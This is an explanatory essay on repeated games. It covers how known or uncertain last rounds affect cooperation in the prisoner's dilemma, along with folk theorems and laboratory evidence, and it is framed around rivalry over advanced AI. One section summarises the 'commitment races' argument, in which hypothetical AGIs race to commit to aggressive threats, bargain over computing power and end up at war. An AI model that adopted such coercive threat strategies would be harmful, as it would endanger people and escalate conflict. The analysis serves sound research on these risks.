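# Uncertain endings and cooperation: when an unknown last round restores the shadow of the future

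## Why a known last round destroys cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. One branch, the theory of repeated games, studies parties who meet again and again, such as two shops on one street, two states with a common border, or two companies that bid for the same contracts. Its best-known finding is that selfish parties can cooperate if they expect to meet again, because each can punish the other later for bad behaviour now. But if both sides know which meeting will be the last, the reason to behave well can disappear from that meeting, then from the one before it, and so on back to the first. That reason may return if nobody knows which meeting will be the last. This possibility matters for rivalry over advanced AI, where a single future encounter might decide a great deal and nobody knows when it will come.

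### A single encounter

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences for possessing firearms. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Game theorists call silence "cooperation" and confession "defection", and use the same model for arms spending by military rivals and pricing by two firms that share a market.

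In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other player defects. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. This makes mutual defection the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing course alone.

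This reasoning requires only that each player know its own payoffs and prefer more points to fewer. Neither has to know whether the other is rational or what the other wants.

### What repetition adds

Now suppose that the same two players repeat this encounter (the "stage game") several times, and that each sees what the other did in earlier rounds. Their choices can then depend on past moves. A player following tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player following grim trigger, a much harsher strategy, cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every round after that.

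Over ten rounds against a grim trigger player, steady cooperation earns 3 points a round, or 30 in all. Defecting in round 1 earns 5 points once and at most 1 point in each of the nine remaining rounds, or at most 14 in all. The defector gains 2 points in the first round but loses at least 2 in every later one. *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod, 2000) describes this "shadow of the future", the influence of expected later encounters on what a player does now, as a basis for cooperation even among egoists.

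Reputation is a wider form of the same thing. A party's reputation is what others expect of it based on its past actions. Those others may be the same rival, or outsiders who watched and might deal with the party later. In both cases, a good reputation is valuable because of future encounters, so a party with none ahead gains nothing from it, at least nothing that these payoffs include.

### From round 10 back to round 1

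If both players know from the start that the game has ten rounds, they can reason by backward induction, working out the last round first and then each earlier round back to the beginning.

Players can't reward or punish what happens in round 10, because no round follows it. Round 10 is therefore equivalent to a single encounter, where defection is better whatever the other side does. A player can work this out without knowing how its rival reasons, as long as it knows that the round is the last one, knows its own payoffs and is rational in the minimal sense of wanting more points.

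That changes in round 9. Cooperating then could benefit a player only if it led the rival to cooperate in round 10, which it cannot do if the rival will defect in round 10 regardless. To be sure of this, the player has to know that the rival is rational and also knows when the game ends. The player then has only round 9's payoffs to consider, and defects.

In round 8, a player must be sure that the rival will defect in round 9 whatever happens now. But the rival's reason for defecting in round 9 depends on what the rival knows about the player, so the player must know that the rival knows that the player is rational and knows the end date. Each earlier round adds another "knows that the other knows", and by round 1 the reasoning has nine such steps. If the players meet every one of these conditions, both defect in all ten rounds and finish with 10 points each instead of 30.

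Game theorists have generally covered the whole chain by assuming common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class may know privately that the teacher will be late, while thinking that nobody else does. Once a student announces it aloud, everyone also knows that the others know. Cristina Bicchieri, in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* (online 2022), argues that the induction requires only a limited number of levels of knowledge, proportional to the length of the game. She argues that the number has to be finite because full common knowledge of rationality makes the theory inconsistent at some point in the game.

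David Hume's example of two farmers shows this chain of reasoning in its shortest form, and is perhaps the earliest example of such an argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge*. One farmer's corn ripens today and the neighbour's ripens tomorrow. If the neighbour helps today, the farmer gains nothing by returning the help tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and stays at home. Only the neighbour, who decides first, has to know anything about the other's rationality.

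The same collapse occurs if the players start by cooperating and then improve their plans. Against grim trigger, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points rather than 30. If both players adopt that plan, each gets 28. Each could then get 30 by defecting from round 9 instead. Once both do that, each gets 26, and each would do better to defect from round 8. Every step gives the player who takes it 2 extra points but, when the other follows, leaves both with 2 fewer than before the step. This process, called unravelling, leads to defection in every round however long the game. *Inductive Reasoning in Repeated Games* traces the argument to Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957.

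### How far to trust the argument

Real players rarely behave this way from the start. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma one hundred times in a row, and the pair did not settle into unconditional defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people generally play long games of fixed length much like games of indeterminate length until the final few rounds.

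One explanation is that backward induction depends on what players know about each other, and a little doubt can undermine it. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a rational player thinks there is some chance that the other simply plays tit for tat, there are equilibria in which both cooperate until near the end. A deeper objection to backward induction concerns what players should believe after someone departs from the predicted path. If two players have cooperated for eight rounds, backward induction still requires each to be certain that the other will defect in round 9. Ken Binmore argues in *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge* that rational players would not necessarily keep to their backward-induction strategies after such a departure.

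These objections seriously weaken the claim that a known end must ruin cooperation from round 1. They do much less to weaken the case for defecting in round 10, where defection is the better choice whatever a player believes about the other. Cooperation can also unravel slowly. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, ran simulations in which the more successful strategies spread through a population. Partial cooperation could flourish for extended periods, but defectors eventually exploited and extinguished it.

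In most of these accounts, cooperation survives because the players lack some knowledge or reasoning ability, so better reasoners who understood each other well might cooperate less.

### Commitment races and the appeal to reputation

In writing on AI, one worry about very capable reasoners concerns threats. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will readily threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats unless it cares enough about its reputation to resist. In a game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. If two of these agents play, each wants to be the first to throw its steering wheel out of the window, because the other then has to swerve.

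When every agent sees this, the result is a commitment race, in which each rushes to commit to an aggressive demand before it learns what the others have committed to. Among AIs, the demands might concern how to divide computing power or how to specify a successor system that several AIs train together. Both are among the examples in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*.

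Agents in a hurry may make bad commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with roughly the full range of human abilities) that each resolve early on to punish bullies severely. They happen to use different formulas for a fair share, so a demand that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war. Kokotajlo presents the argument as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and is not certain that the problem is big.

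A common reply is that reputation will hold such agents back. Brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, partly because people expect to deal with each other again. Kokotajlo grants this for ordinary stakes, noting that even a purely calculating child will not hand over lunch money if doing so invites more bullying later. Similarly, an aggressor that expects to need partners later has reason to avoid a reputation for extortion. Repetition gives each side something to lose, though it is not a complete cure, since it can make a great many outcomes stable (the "folk theorem"), including some that heavily favour whoever committed first.

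The objection to this reply is that one encounter may matter more than all the reputation a party could lose in it. A decisive encounter like this has far higher stakes than usual and may end or permanently reshape the relationship. Kokotajlo adds that reputation may have little influence on AGIs anyway, partly because they could make more devastating threats and partly because they may not believe they live among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness.

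Anni Leskelä (2020) argues in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that if stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later. A clean record in small matters is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will act in a large one. Rising stakes also shorten the expected future, because it becomes possible to wipe out a rival. A commenter on Leskelä's post replied that early dealings give the parties a chance to steer towards a world in which many small encounters, rather than a few large ones, decide the important questions. That seems right, but it is a reason to prevent a decisive encounter and offers little reassurance about how the parties would behave in one.

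### What nobody knows about the decisive encounter

A decisive encounter resembles round 10 with a larger prize, except that players know in advance when round 10 will come. Rivals over advanced AI cannot know when their decisive encounter will come or be sure that there will be one.

In Axelrod's account, players have an incentive to cooperate because they don't know when the game will end. The idea dates from the time of Flood and Dresher's experiments, when the mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, distinguished games with a fixed number of rounds from games that go on indefinitely. If no round is known to be the last, backward induction has nowhere to start. Uncertainty about when, or whether, the decisive encounter over AI will come might therefore help rivals cooperate. That depends on what exactly they don't know, and there are at least four possibilities.

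The most obvious uncertainty is the date. Rivals may feel certain that a decisive encounter is coming without knowing whether it is one year away or twenty. Until then, any ordinary dispute may be followed by many others or by none, so a party that behaves badly in it may have to live with the consequences.

The encounter might also never happen, because capabilities might spread evenly enough that no single confrontation settles anything. The relationship would then continue, and a good reputation would keep its value. Other things equal, a party that thinks this likely has more future dealings to protect than one that is certain the encounter will come but doesn't know when.

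The parties might not recognise the final encounter when it arrives, because a negotiation over computing power could look much like the ten negotiations before it. If they can tell that this one is different, they are in the same position as players in round 10 from the moment they realise it, and their earlier ignorance of the date no longer affects which choice benefits them most. If they cannot tell, they may act with their usual restraint. It is also possible that only one side will recognise it.

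Finally, the parties may not know who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a future in which major powers such as the United States and China agree to share some future resources while both are unsure which of them might otherwise dominate. This uncertainty makes a share of the prize look better to both sides than a gamble on the whole, but it does not lengthen the game or add a later round in which to punish anyone. The appeal of sharing can fade once one side pulls clearly ahead, and the agreement still has to bind the winner afterwards, when the loser may be unable to enforce it.

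## How a constant chance of ending restores cooperation

The simplest model of an unknown ending gives every round the same chance of being the last. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, and after each round a coin toss decides whether they play again. Both know the odds but not how long the game will last. Game theorists call the chance of another round the continuation probability and write it as δ, so here δ is 0.5. A game that ends at random like this is called an indefinite game, and one with a known last round is called a finite game.

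### The threshold for grim trigger

In the university lecture notes *Game Theory*, Pommey works out when it is an equilibrium for both players to follow grim trigger, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 points in the current round. There is a chance δ that another round follows, worth 3 more points, a chance δ² of one after that, and so on. The expected total is

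3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now earns 5, but the other side then defects in every later round, so each of those is worth only 1:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threshold rises with the temptation to defect. Pommey calculates that if defecting on a cooperator earned 100 points rather than 5, δ would have to be at least 97/99, or about 0.98.

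The threat is also credible to rational players, because once both expect defection, neither gains by cooperating. Delaying defection doesn't help either, since the comparison is the same in every later round. A harsher punishment wouldn't lower the threshold, because a player can always get at least 1 point a round by defecting. Below 0.5, then, no threat can keep two selfish players cooperating in every round.

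### Two expected rounds and two certain rounds

The expected number of rounds, counting the current one, is 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), which is two when δ is 0.5. Cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium in a game that lasts two rounds on average, even though rational players who know they have exactly two rounds will defect in both.

In the finite game, a player who reaches round 2 knows that no rounds follow. In the coin-toss game, a player at the same point still expects one more round on average, just as in round 1. Defecting gains 2 points now but loses an expected 2 points later, so it brings no net gain on average. The same is true in every round the game reaches, so there is no known last round from which backward induction can start.

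Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, compares a game that lasts exactly eight periods with one that lasts eight on average. After seven periods, the fixed game has one left, while the random game, if still going, is expected to last another eight. Rasmusen adds that imposing a last period, however distant, would change the random game radically. The argument for cooperation can also fail if the chance of stopping rises towards certainty over time.

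Half of coin-toss games end after one round, and only about one in a thousand reaches an eleventh. A player who cooperates in a one-round game gives up 2 points with no chance to recover them, so the only reason to cooperate is that the game might last much longer.

The ending in this model also carries no payoff of its own. Rasmusen points out that adding a lump-sum payment at the end would generally make no difference, because the players cannot control when it arrives. A decisive encounter over AI would be different if a party's earlier conduct affected its chance of winning.

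### What the folk theorem allows

Grim trigger illustrates a more general result. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than they would get in some equilibrium of the single encounter. If anyone deviates, they all switch to that equilibrium permanently.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended this to any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. In their two-player version, after a deviation, each player holds the other's payoff down for a set number of rounds, and then both return to the original plan. If either deviates during these rounds, the punishment starts again.

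The theorem requires players to put enough weight on the future, and the weight needed depends on the outcome they want to sustain. They must also be able to see what the others did in earlier rounds. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin also require payoffs that make it possible to punish one player while rewarding those who carry out the punishment. In their counterexample, three players always receive identical payoffs, so no one can punish a deviator without suffering the same loss.

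Many of the outcomes that the theorem allows are unfair. Suppose both players cooperate in odd rounds, but in even rounds Ann defects while Bob cooperates. Over a long game, Ann averages 4 points a round and Bob averages 1.5. If either breaks the pattern, both defect for good. Permanent defection would give each of them only 1 point a round, which is less than even Bob gets from the pattern, so neither gains by breaking it when δ is 0.85.

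Defection in every round is still an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ, because a player who is sure that the other will always defect loses a point each time it cooperates. Rasmusen shows that, under fairly mild conditions, patient players could produce any sequence of moves over a finite stretch of the game and still be in equilibrium, so watching them for a while could never prove the theory wrong.

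A constant chance of ending makes cooperation possible between selfish players who understand the game perfectly, whereas in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma it is impossible. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* still rejects random end dates as a satisfactory escape from the paradox that repetition seems not to matter, which is fair if an escape has to predict cooperation. Whether the players actually cooperate depends partly on what each expects the other to do, and a stricter threshold that accounts for this uncertainty predicts behaviour better.

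### Impatience has the same effect as a risk of stopping

The calculation so far treats a point in the next round as worth just as much as a point now, provided that the next round takes place. Most people and organisations would rather have the point now. Let *d* be the weight that a player puts on a point one round ahead, where 1 means complete patience. The next round then counts for δ × *d*, because it may not happen and is worth less if it does. Rasmusen and Pommey both combine the two into a single discount factor. For the payoffs used here, the condition for cooperation becomes

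δ × *d* ≥ 0.5.

A relationship with a 10% chance of ending after each round lasts ten rounds on average. If a player values points in the next round at half of what they are worth now, multiplying that by the 90% chance of another round gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the player defects. A perfectly patient player in the coin-toss game expects only two rounds, but the product reaches 0.5. A long expected relationship may therefore not stop a party from defecting if it cares mostly about the present, such as a company that will run out of money unless it wins its next contract.

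The time between encounters matters for the same reason, since a reward next year usually counts for less than one next week. Both players also have to meet the condition, because under grim trigger one player's defection ends cooperation. Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2024), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, point out that most experiments on repeated games have given the players identical discounting, although people in real interactions often discount the future differently.

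Kim (2017), in *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics*, varied patience while holding the chance of stopping constant. At Brown University, 226 students played prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with probability 0.75. They made all their decisions in one session, but Kim paid them for successive rounds either a week or a month apart. On average, the students valued money paid a week later at about 90% of the same amount paid earlier, and money paid a month later at about 87%.

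Students on weekly payments cooperated in 83% of first rounds, compared with 71% for those on monthly payments. The difference appeared only after students had gained some experience, and it was not statistically significant when Kim counted all rounds. Another group, which was also paid monthly but had to wait a month for the first payment, cooperated in 83% of first rounds, which suggests that the prospect of immediate money had encouraged defection. The published version, *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation* (Kim, 2023), reports the same two effects.

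The formula does not predict this difference, because with Kim's payoffs cooperation is an equilibrium once *d* reaches 0.44, and both averages were far above that. Patience seems to influence which equilibrium people choose, as well as whether a cooperative one exists.

### Stopping and discounting in the laboratory

If a chance of ending affects players in the same way as impatience, they should behave alike in a game that may end at any moment and in one that continues while its payoffs shrink. Fréchette and Yuksel tested this in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (2016) with 192 students at New York University. They compared four ways of creating an indefinite game, each with a combined discount factor of 0.75.

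The standard method was random stopping, with a 25% chance of ending after each round. In the block version, students played four rounds at a time and only then learned whether the game had already ended. Any rounds after the end did not count. The other two methods began with four guaranteed rounds in which the payoffs shrank by a quarter each time. One then switched to random stopping, while the other finished with a single choice between "grim trigger" and "always defect", with payoffs that represented the rest of the game.

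Each student played twelve games in which δ had to be at least 0.29 for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. Fréchette and Yuksel then reduced the reward for mutual cooperation, which raised the threshold to 0.86, and had the students play six more games. The table gives the percentage of first-round choices that were cooperative.

| Method | Threshold 0.29 (cooperation can be an equilibrium) | Threshold 0.86 (it cannot) |
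|---|---|---|
| Random stopping | 75% | 20% |
| Random stopping, in blocks of four rounds | 61% | 18% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then random stopping | 53% | 25% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then one final choice | 68% | 18% |

Cooperation fell sharply under all four methods when the threshold rose above 0.75, as the theory predicts. But the 68% for the final-choice method is misleading. Students using that method could punish an earlier defection by choosing "always defect" at the end, but experienced students hardly ever did. Among students who cooperated in round 1, those whose opponent also cooperated in that round were only 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round 5 than those whose opponent defected. The difference was 62 points under the other three methods combined. Under the final-choice method, cooperation also declined over the first four rounds, much as it does in finite games.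 A valuable future decision was not enough to restrain these students, because they did not base that decision on how the other player had behaved.

Games that started with shrinking payoffs had the same incentives as games with random stopping throughout and a longer expected length, seven rounds instead of four, but first-round cooperation was 22 percentage points lower. Fréchette and Yuksel estimate that 26% of students in these games followed a strategy of always defecting, compared with 14% under random stopping throughout, and that 10% followed grim trigger, compared with 32%. They had expected longer games to increase cooperation, if length had any effect.

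Some of the 22-point gap may come from how the experimenters presented the game rather than from discounting. The block method involved no discounting and had the same chance of stopping as the standard method, but first-round cooperation was still 14 points lower. The experimenters also ran only three sessions of each method. Still, the results suggest that two relationships with the same discount factor can turn out differently if one is likely to end soon and the other is likely to last but involves impatient people.

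### Payment rules and attitudes to risk

The equivalence also assumes that players care only about their average winnings. The coin-toss game is exactly at the threshold, so steady cooperation and immediate defection both earn 6 points on average. If the game stops after one round, the cooperator has 3 points and the defector has 5. After two rounds both have 6, and after four the cooperator has 12 and the defector has 8. The cooperator's winnings vary more with the length of the game, so a player who dislikes risk will defect at the threshold and needs a δ somewhat above 0.5 to cooperate.

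This changes if the experimenter pays only for the last round. Cooperation is then the safe choice, because a steady cooperator gets 3 points whenever the game ends, while a defector gets 5 if it ends immediately and 1 if it goes on. The threshold is still 0.5 for a player indifferent to risk, but it falls to about 0.41 for one whose satisfaction rises with the square root of the payment. If the experimenter instead paid for one round drawn at random from those played, early rounds would count for too much, because every game has a first round and few have a tenth. The threshold would then rise to about 0.72, even for a player indifferent to risk.

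The choice between the first two rules may matter little in practice. Fréchette and Yuksel report that *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games* (Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo, 2013) found no difference in behaviour between payment for all rounds and payment for the last round only. Fréchette and Yuksel also consider ordinary levels of risk aversion too low to matter in most experiments of this kind. But the students they tested earned little more than $20 each on average, and a party that stood to lose everything might treat the same odds very differently.

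## When the chance of ending changes, or the game must end by a known date

A random ending does not help rational players cooperate if they know the game cannot go past a certain round. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has a 10% chance of stopping after each round, and both players know it will stop after round 100 at the latest. Only about one game in 34,000 would reach round 100, so the cap shortens the average game only from 10 rounds to 9.9997.

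A known latest possible round destroys cooperation between perfectly rational players, even if the game will probably end much sooner. Suppose the game must end by round 100. In round 99 the players have a 90% chance of playing again, but they already know that both would defect in round 100, so neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99. Backward induction extends this reasoning to every earlier round.

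### Does every relationship have a last possible round?

The folk theorems for random endings require that another round always be possible. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, calls this use of infinity "technically nice, but ultimately hard to justify", because people, societies and presumably humanity have finite lifespans.

Gregory Kavka had used the same fact in 1983 to argue on behalf of Hobbes's "Foole", a character who sees no advantage in cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a shopkeeper called Jones and a customer called Smith. Jones cannot make more than one sale a second and will not live for a thousand years, so the two will never do more than a trillion deals. If this is common knowledge between them, they can work back from the trillionth deal to today's and conclude that neither has a reason to deal honestly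 even once.

Carroll (1987), in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, made the argument more mathematical. Carroll found no cooperative equilibria in dilemmas that must end at some point but have no fixed length, and concluded that the cooperative equilibria of infinitely repeated games may matter less than people had thought.

Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, reply that Carroll's games reduce to ordinary finite games, and propose a model based on probabilities instead. The coin-toss game from the previous section has no round by which it must have ended, but it is easy to confuse with Carroll's games because it is also practically certain to end.

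Which model fits Smith and Jones depends on what they would believe if they got near the limit. At one sale a second, a trillion deals would take more than 30,000 years. Anyone who had traded for that long would have stopped believing that shopkeepers die within a thousand years, and would have no particular reason to think the trillionth deal was the last. For the induction to start, both must be sure of the limit now, and each must be sure that both would still believe in it when they got there, which is a much stronger assumption than that people die.

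The proof also requires more than each player being sure of some limit. A commenter in the online discussion *How do we really escape prisoners dilemmas* asks whether it still works if one player rules out a trillion rounds and the other rules out two trillion. It does if both know, and know that the other knows, that the game can't go past two trillion. But if neither has any idea how high the other's limit might be, there is no round in which each can count on the other to defect.

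The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the standard model of random endings does not describe people in this position. Players in that model know the chance of continuing after every round, so if the game had a limit, they would know exactly when that chance first dropped to zero, but Smith and Jones know only a very generous upper bound.

A weaker version of the argument needs no limit on the number of rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Becker and Cudd noticed that backward induction can begin wherever the chance of continuing becomes small enough and stays small. With the payoffs used here, a player who is meant to cooperate can always gain at least 1 point by defecting. Punishment can reduce that player's payoff by at most 4 points in each later round, from the best payoff of 5 to the 1 point that anyone can secure by defecting. Once the players expect less than a quarter of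 a round to follow, on average, no threat can deter defection. They will defect from then on, and they can work backwards from that point.

The Stanford Encyclopedia considers this version no more realistic, because Smith and Jones would each have to calculate the precise day on which their future became too short to matter, and expect the other to have done the same. This slightly overstates the difficulty. They could start their reasoning from any later day, as long as both were sure that the future would be too short by then. But they would still need to share that certainty, and it is hard to see where they would get it in most long relationships.

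Even players who accept a limit may lose almost nothing by ignoring it. In the 100-round game, a player who cooperates in every round against grim trigger gives up 2 points in round 100. Few games last that long, so the expected loss at the start is less than a ten-thousandth of a point. Game theorists call a pair of strategies an epsilon-equilibrium if neither player could gain more than some small amount by switching strategies. Skyrms counts this tolerance for small losses as one way to rescue cooperation in games with a finite limit. Limited reasoning is another. Neyman showed in 1985 that a player with too little memory to count the rounds can't play tit for tat until the last round and then defect.

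However, Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, point out that a loss may be trivial compared with a player's winnings over the whole game and still be large compared with what remains near the end. A player who reaches round 100, for example, can choose between 3 points and 5. A very distant limit therefore probably does little harm to cooperation today, but a limit a few rounds away could do a lot.

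### When the chance of another round falls towards one half

The chance of stopping can also rise from round to round without ever reaching 1. A more general rule then replaces the 0.5 threshold for a constant chance. Defecting against grim trigger gains 2 points now and loses 2 in every later round, so steady cooperation is an equilibrium if, in every round the players might reach, the expected number of later rounds is at least one.

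Benoît and Krishna give an example in which the continuation probability in round *t* is

δₜ = 1/2 + γᵗ/2,

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The probability falls towards 50% but never reaches it, and the closer γ is to 1, the more slowly it falls. Their prisoner's dilemma has slightly different payoffs from the one used so far. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points and mutual defection earns 0, while a player who cooperates alone loses 3. The temptation payoff, for defecting on a cooperator, is either 5 or 4.

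If it is 5, a player who defects gains 3 points now but loses 2 in each later round, so cooperation requires the players to expect at least 1.5 more rounds. But as the continuation probability falls towards 50%, the expected number of further rounds falls towards one. It eventually drops below 1.5, after which mutual cooperation is impossible. Taking turns to give way doesn't help, because the player who gives way loses 3 points, and by then the two players together can expect only about 2 points from all later turns. So they defect from that point on, even though the game may well continue, and by backward induction they also defect in every earlier round.

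If the temptation payoff is 4, defecting gains only 2 points, and cooperation requires the players to expect at least one more round on average. The expected number is always slightly above one because the continuation probability is always slightly above 50%. Cooperation can therefore last as long as the game does.

The collapse in the first case can depend on extremely unlikely events. If γ is 0.99, the continuation probability starts at 99.5% and the game lasts about 18 rounds on average. Mutual cooperation becomes unsustainable only around round 160, which the players have less than one chance in a billion billion of reaching. In theory, that remote possibility is enough to make them defect in round 1, however patient they are.

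Benoît and Krishna conclude that the distinction between finite and infinite games is of limited use. The two cases have the same continuation probabilities and neither has a final round, yet a one-point difference in the temptation payoff decides whether any cooperation is possible. To them, the important question is whether players late in the game can still be threatened with a large enough loss. But the example is hard to believe as a prediction about behaviour, because people who cooperate through most of a game with a fixed end are unlikely to stop cooperating over a round they will almost certainly never reach.

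### When the chance of another round falls to zero

Bernheim and Dasgupta (1995), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizons*, examine a case even less promising for cooperation, in which the probability of another round approaches zero as the game goes on but never reaches it.

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma this eliminates cooperation, because at some point the players must expect less than a quarter of a round to follow. Benoît and Krishna explain that the same thing happens in any game with a finite number of actions and only one equilibrium when played once. In any other combination of actions, at least one player can gain some minimum amount by deviating, and the future eventually becomes worth less than that amount. Cooperation can survive in games with more than one equilibrium. If each player prefers one equilibrium to another, the players can reward good behaviour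 by playing the better one in late rounds and punish bad behaviour by playing the worse one.

Cooperation can also survive if the players can vary it by very small amounts. Suppose each player chooses a level of cooperation *a* between 0 and 1, which lowers their own score by *a*² points and raises the other player's by *a* points. In a single encounter both would choose 0, though they would do best if both chose 0.5. A level of 0.01 lowers the player's own score by only 0.0001 points and gives the other player a hundred times as much, so the players can sustain it even if the chance of another round is never more than 1%. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the smallest possible concession means giving up a full point.

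As another round becomes less likely, players who can choose how much to cooperate can do so less and less without ever stopping completely. For example, the chance of another round might be 10% after round 1, 1% after round 2, and so on, falling tenfold each time. The players could then sustain cooperation levels of 0.009 in the first round, 0.0009 in the second and 0.00009 in the third. Defecting in round 1 would save a player 0.000081 points but forfeit a 10% chance of about 0.0009 points, which is worth slightly more.

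There is a limit to how fast the chance can fall. For smooth games of this kind, Bernheim and Dasgupta show that some cooperation is possible if, and only if, the sum

½ ln δ₁ + ¼ ln δ₂ + ⅛ ln δ₃ + …

does not go to minus infinity. Here δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the successive continuation probabilities, and ln is the natural logarithm, which becomes a larger and larger negative number as a probability shrinks. Since each logarithm counts for only half as much as the one before, the sum stays finite under most declines that anyone would think of, including the tenfold one above. It fails if the chance goes from one in 100 to one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, with the number of zeros doubling every round.

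The halving comes from how little players give up when they cooperate at levels near zero. In the example, a player gives up the square of the level, so a future benefit can support a level equal to its square root. If another round is nearly certain, a practically worthless level of 0.0001 in one round can support the ideal level of 0.5 four rounds earlier, through levels of about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32 in the rounds between. But if the players know which round is the last, the level is zero in that round and in every round before it.

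Benoît and Krishna use this to show that if a long, patient relationship gives way to a slow enough decline, the threat of losing the small amounts of cooperation left in the decline can be enough to support almost any outcome earlier on. This is good news for rivals whose disputes are matters of degree, such as how much information to share or how many inspectors to admit. However, the model requires each side to observe exactly what the other did, and a real inspector is unlikely to notice a shortfall of a thousandth. Some choices, such as whether to launch an attack, also can't be divided into small amounts.

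### A dangerous period that may pass

In the cases so far, the chance of stopping has only risen, but it may also be high for a while and then fall. Two rivals competing over AI might face such a period if, for a year or two, one breakthrough could put either side permanently ahead, and if their capabilities would otherwise even out afterwards.

Players with the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 might face a round with a 70% chance of stopping, after which the chance drops to 5% per round. If they get through that round, they can expect another 20, in each of which cooperation would earn them 2 points more than mutual defection, or 40 points in all. Defecting in the 70% round gains 2 points but puts those 40 at risk. With a 30% chance of getting through, the expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. Defection would be worthwhile only if the chance of stopping in that round were above 95%.

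The game could instead have the same 70% chance of stopping after this round but allow at most one more. A player who defected now would then lose no future cooperation, because both sides would defect in the final round anyway. An observer who knew only that the relationship would probably end this year could not tell which of the two situations the players were in.

Whether cooperation holds depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. With two rounds in a row at a 70% chance of ending, a player who defects in the first still loses 4.2 points on average. With three in a row, the loss in the first round is about 1.9 points, just under the gain of 2 from defecting, so mutual cooperation fails there. The players can foresee this in the round before the danger begins, when they have only about 1.8 points to lose, so they defect then too. Steady cooperation unravels back to round 1, although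 it could still start later if the game survived the first dangerous round.

In theory, the players could prevent this by drawing lots to decide which of them cooperates alone in the first dangerous round. The loser of the draw gives up only 1 point by cooperating, which is less than the 1.9 at stake, and the arrangement leaves enough value in the future to support mutual cooperation in all the other rounds. It would be hard to persuade a government or a company to accept this agreement, particularly if the stakes in that round were higher than usual.

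### An ending that may never come

Players may also doubt whether the end is coming at all. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that it is. If it is, each round has a 10% chance of being the last, and if it isn't, the game goes on. The chance that the first round will be the last is therefore 5%.

Every quiet round is some evidence that the end isn't coming. If it were, the chance of getting through ten rounds would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, whereas if it were not, survival would be certain. After ten quiet rounds, the probability that the end is coming falls from 50% to

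0.35/(0.35 + 1) ≈ 26%,

and the chance of stopping in the next round falls to a tenth of that, or about 2.6%. The players have more reason to cooperate than they had at the beginning.

Rounds that pass without the game ending have the opposite effect if the game must end by a known date. The table compares the example above with a game that must end within 40 rounds and is equally likely to end after any of them.

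| Quiet rounds so far | Chance that the next round is the last, if the end may never come | Chance that the next round is the last, if the end must come within 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 30 | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| 39 | 0.2% | 100.0% |

Rational players would defect from the start in the game with the deadline, because they know it cannot continue past round 40. This is true even though that game is half as likely as the other game to stop in the first round.

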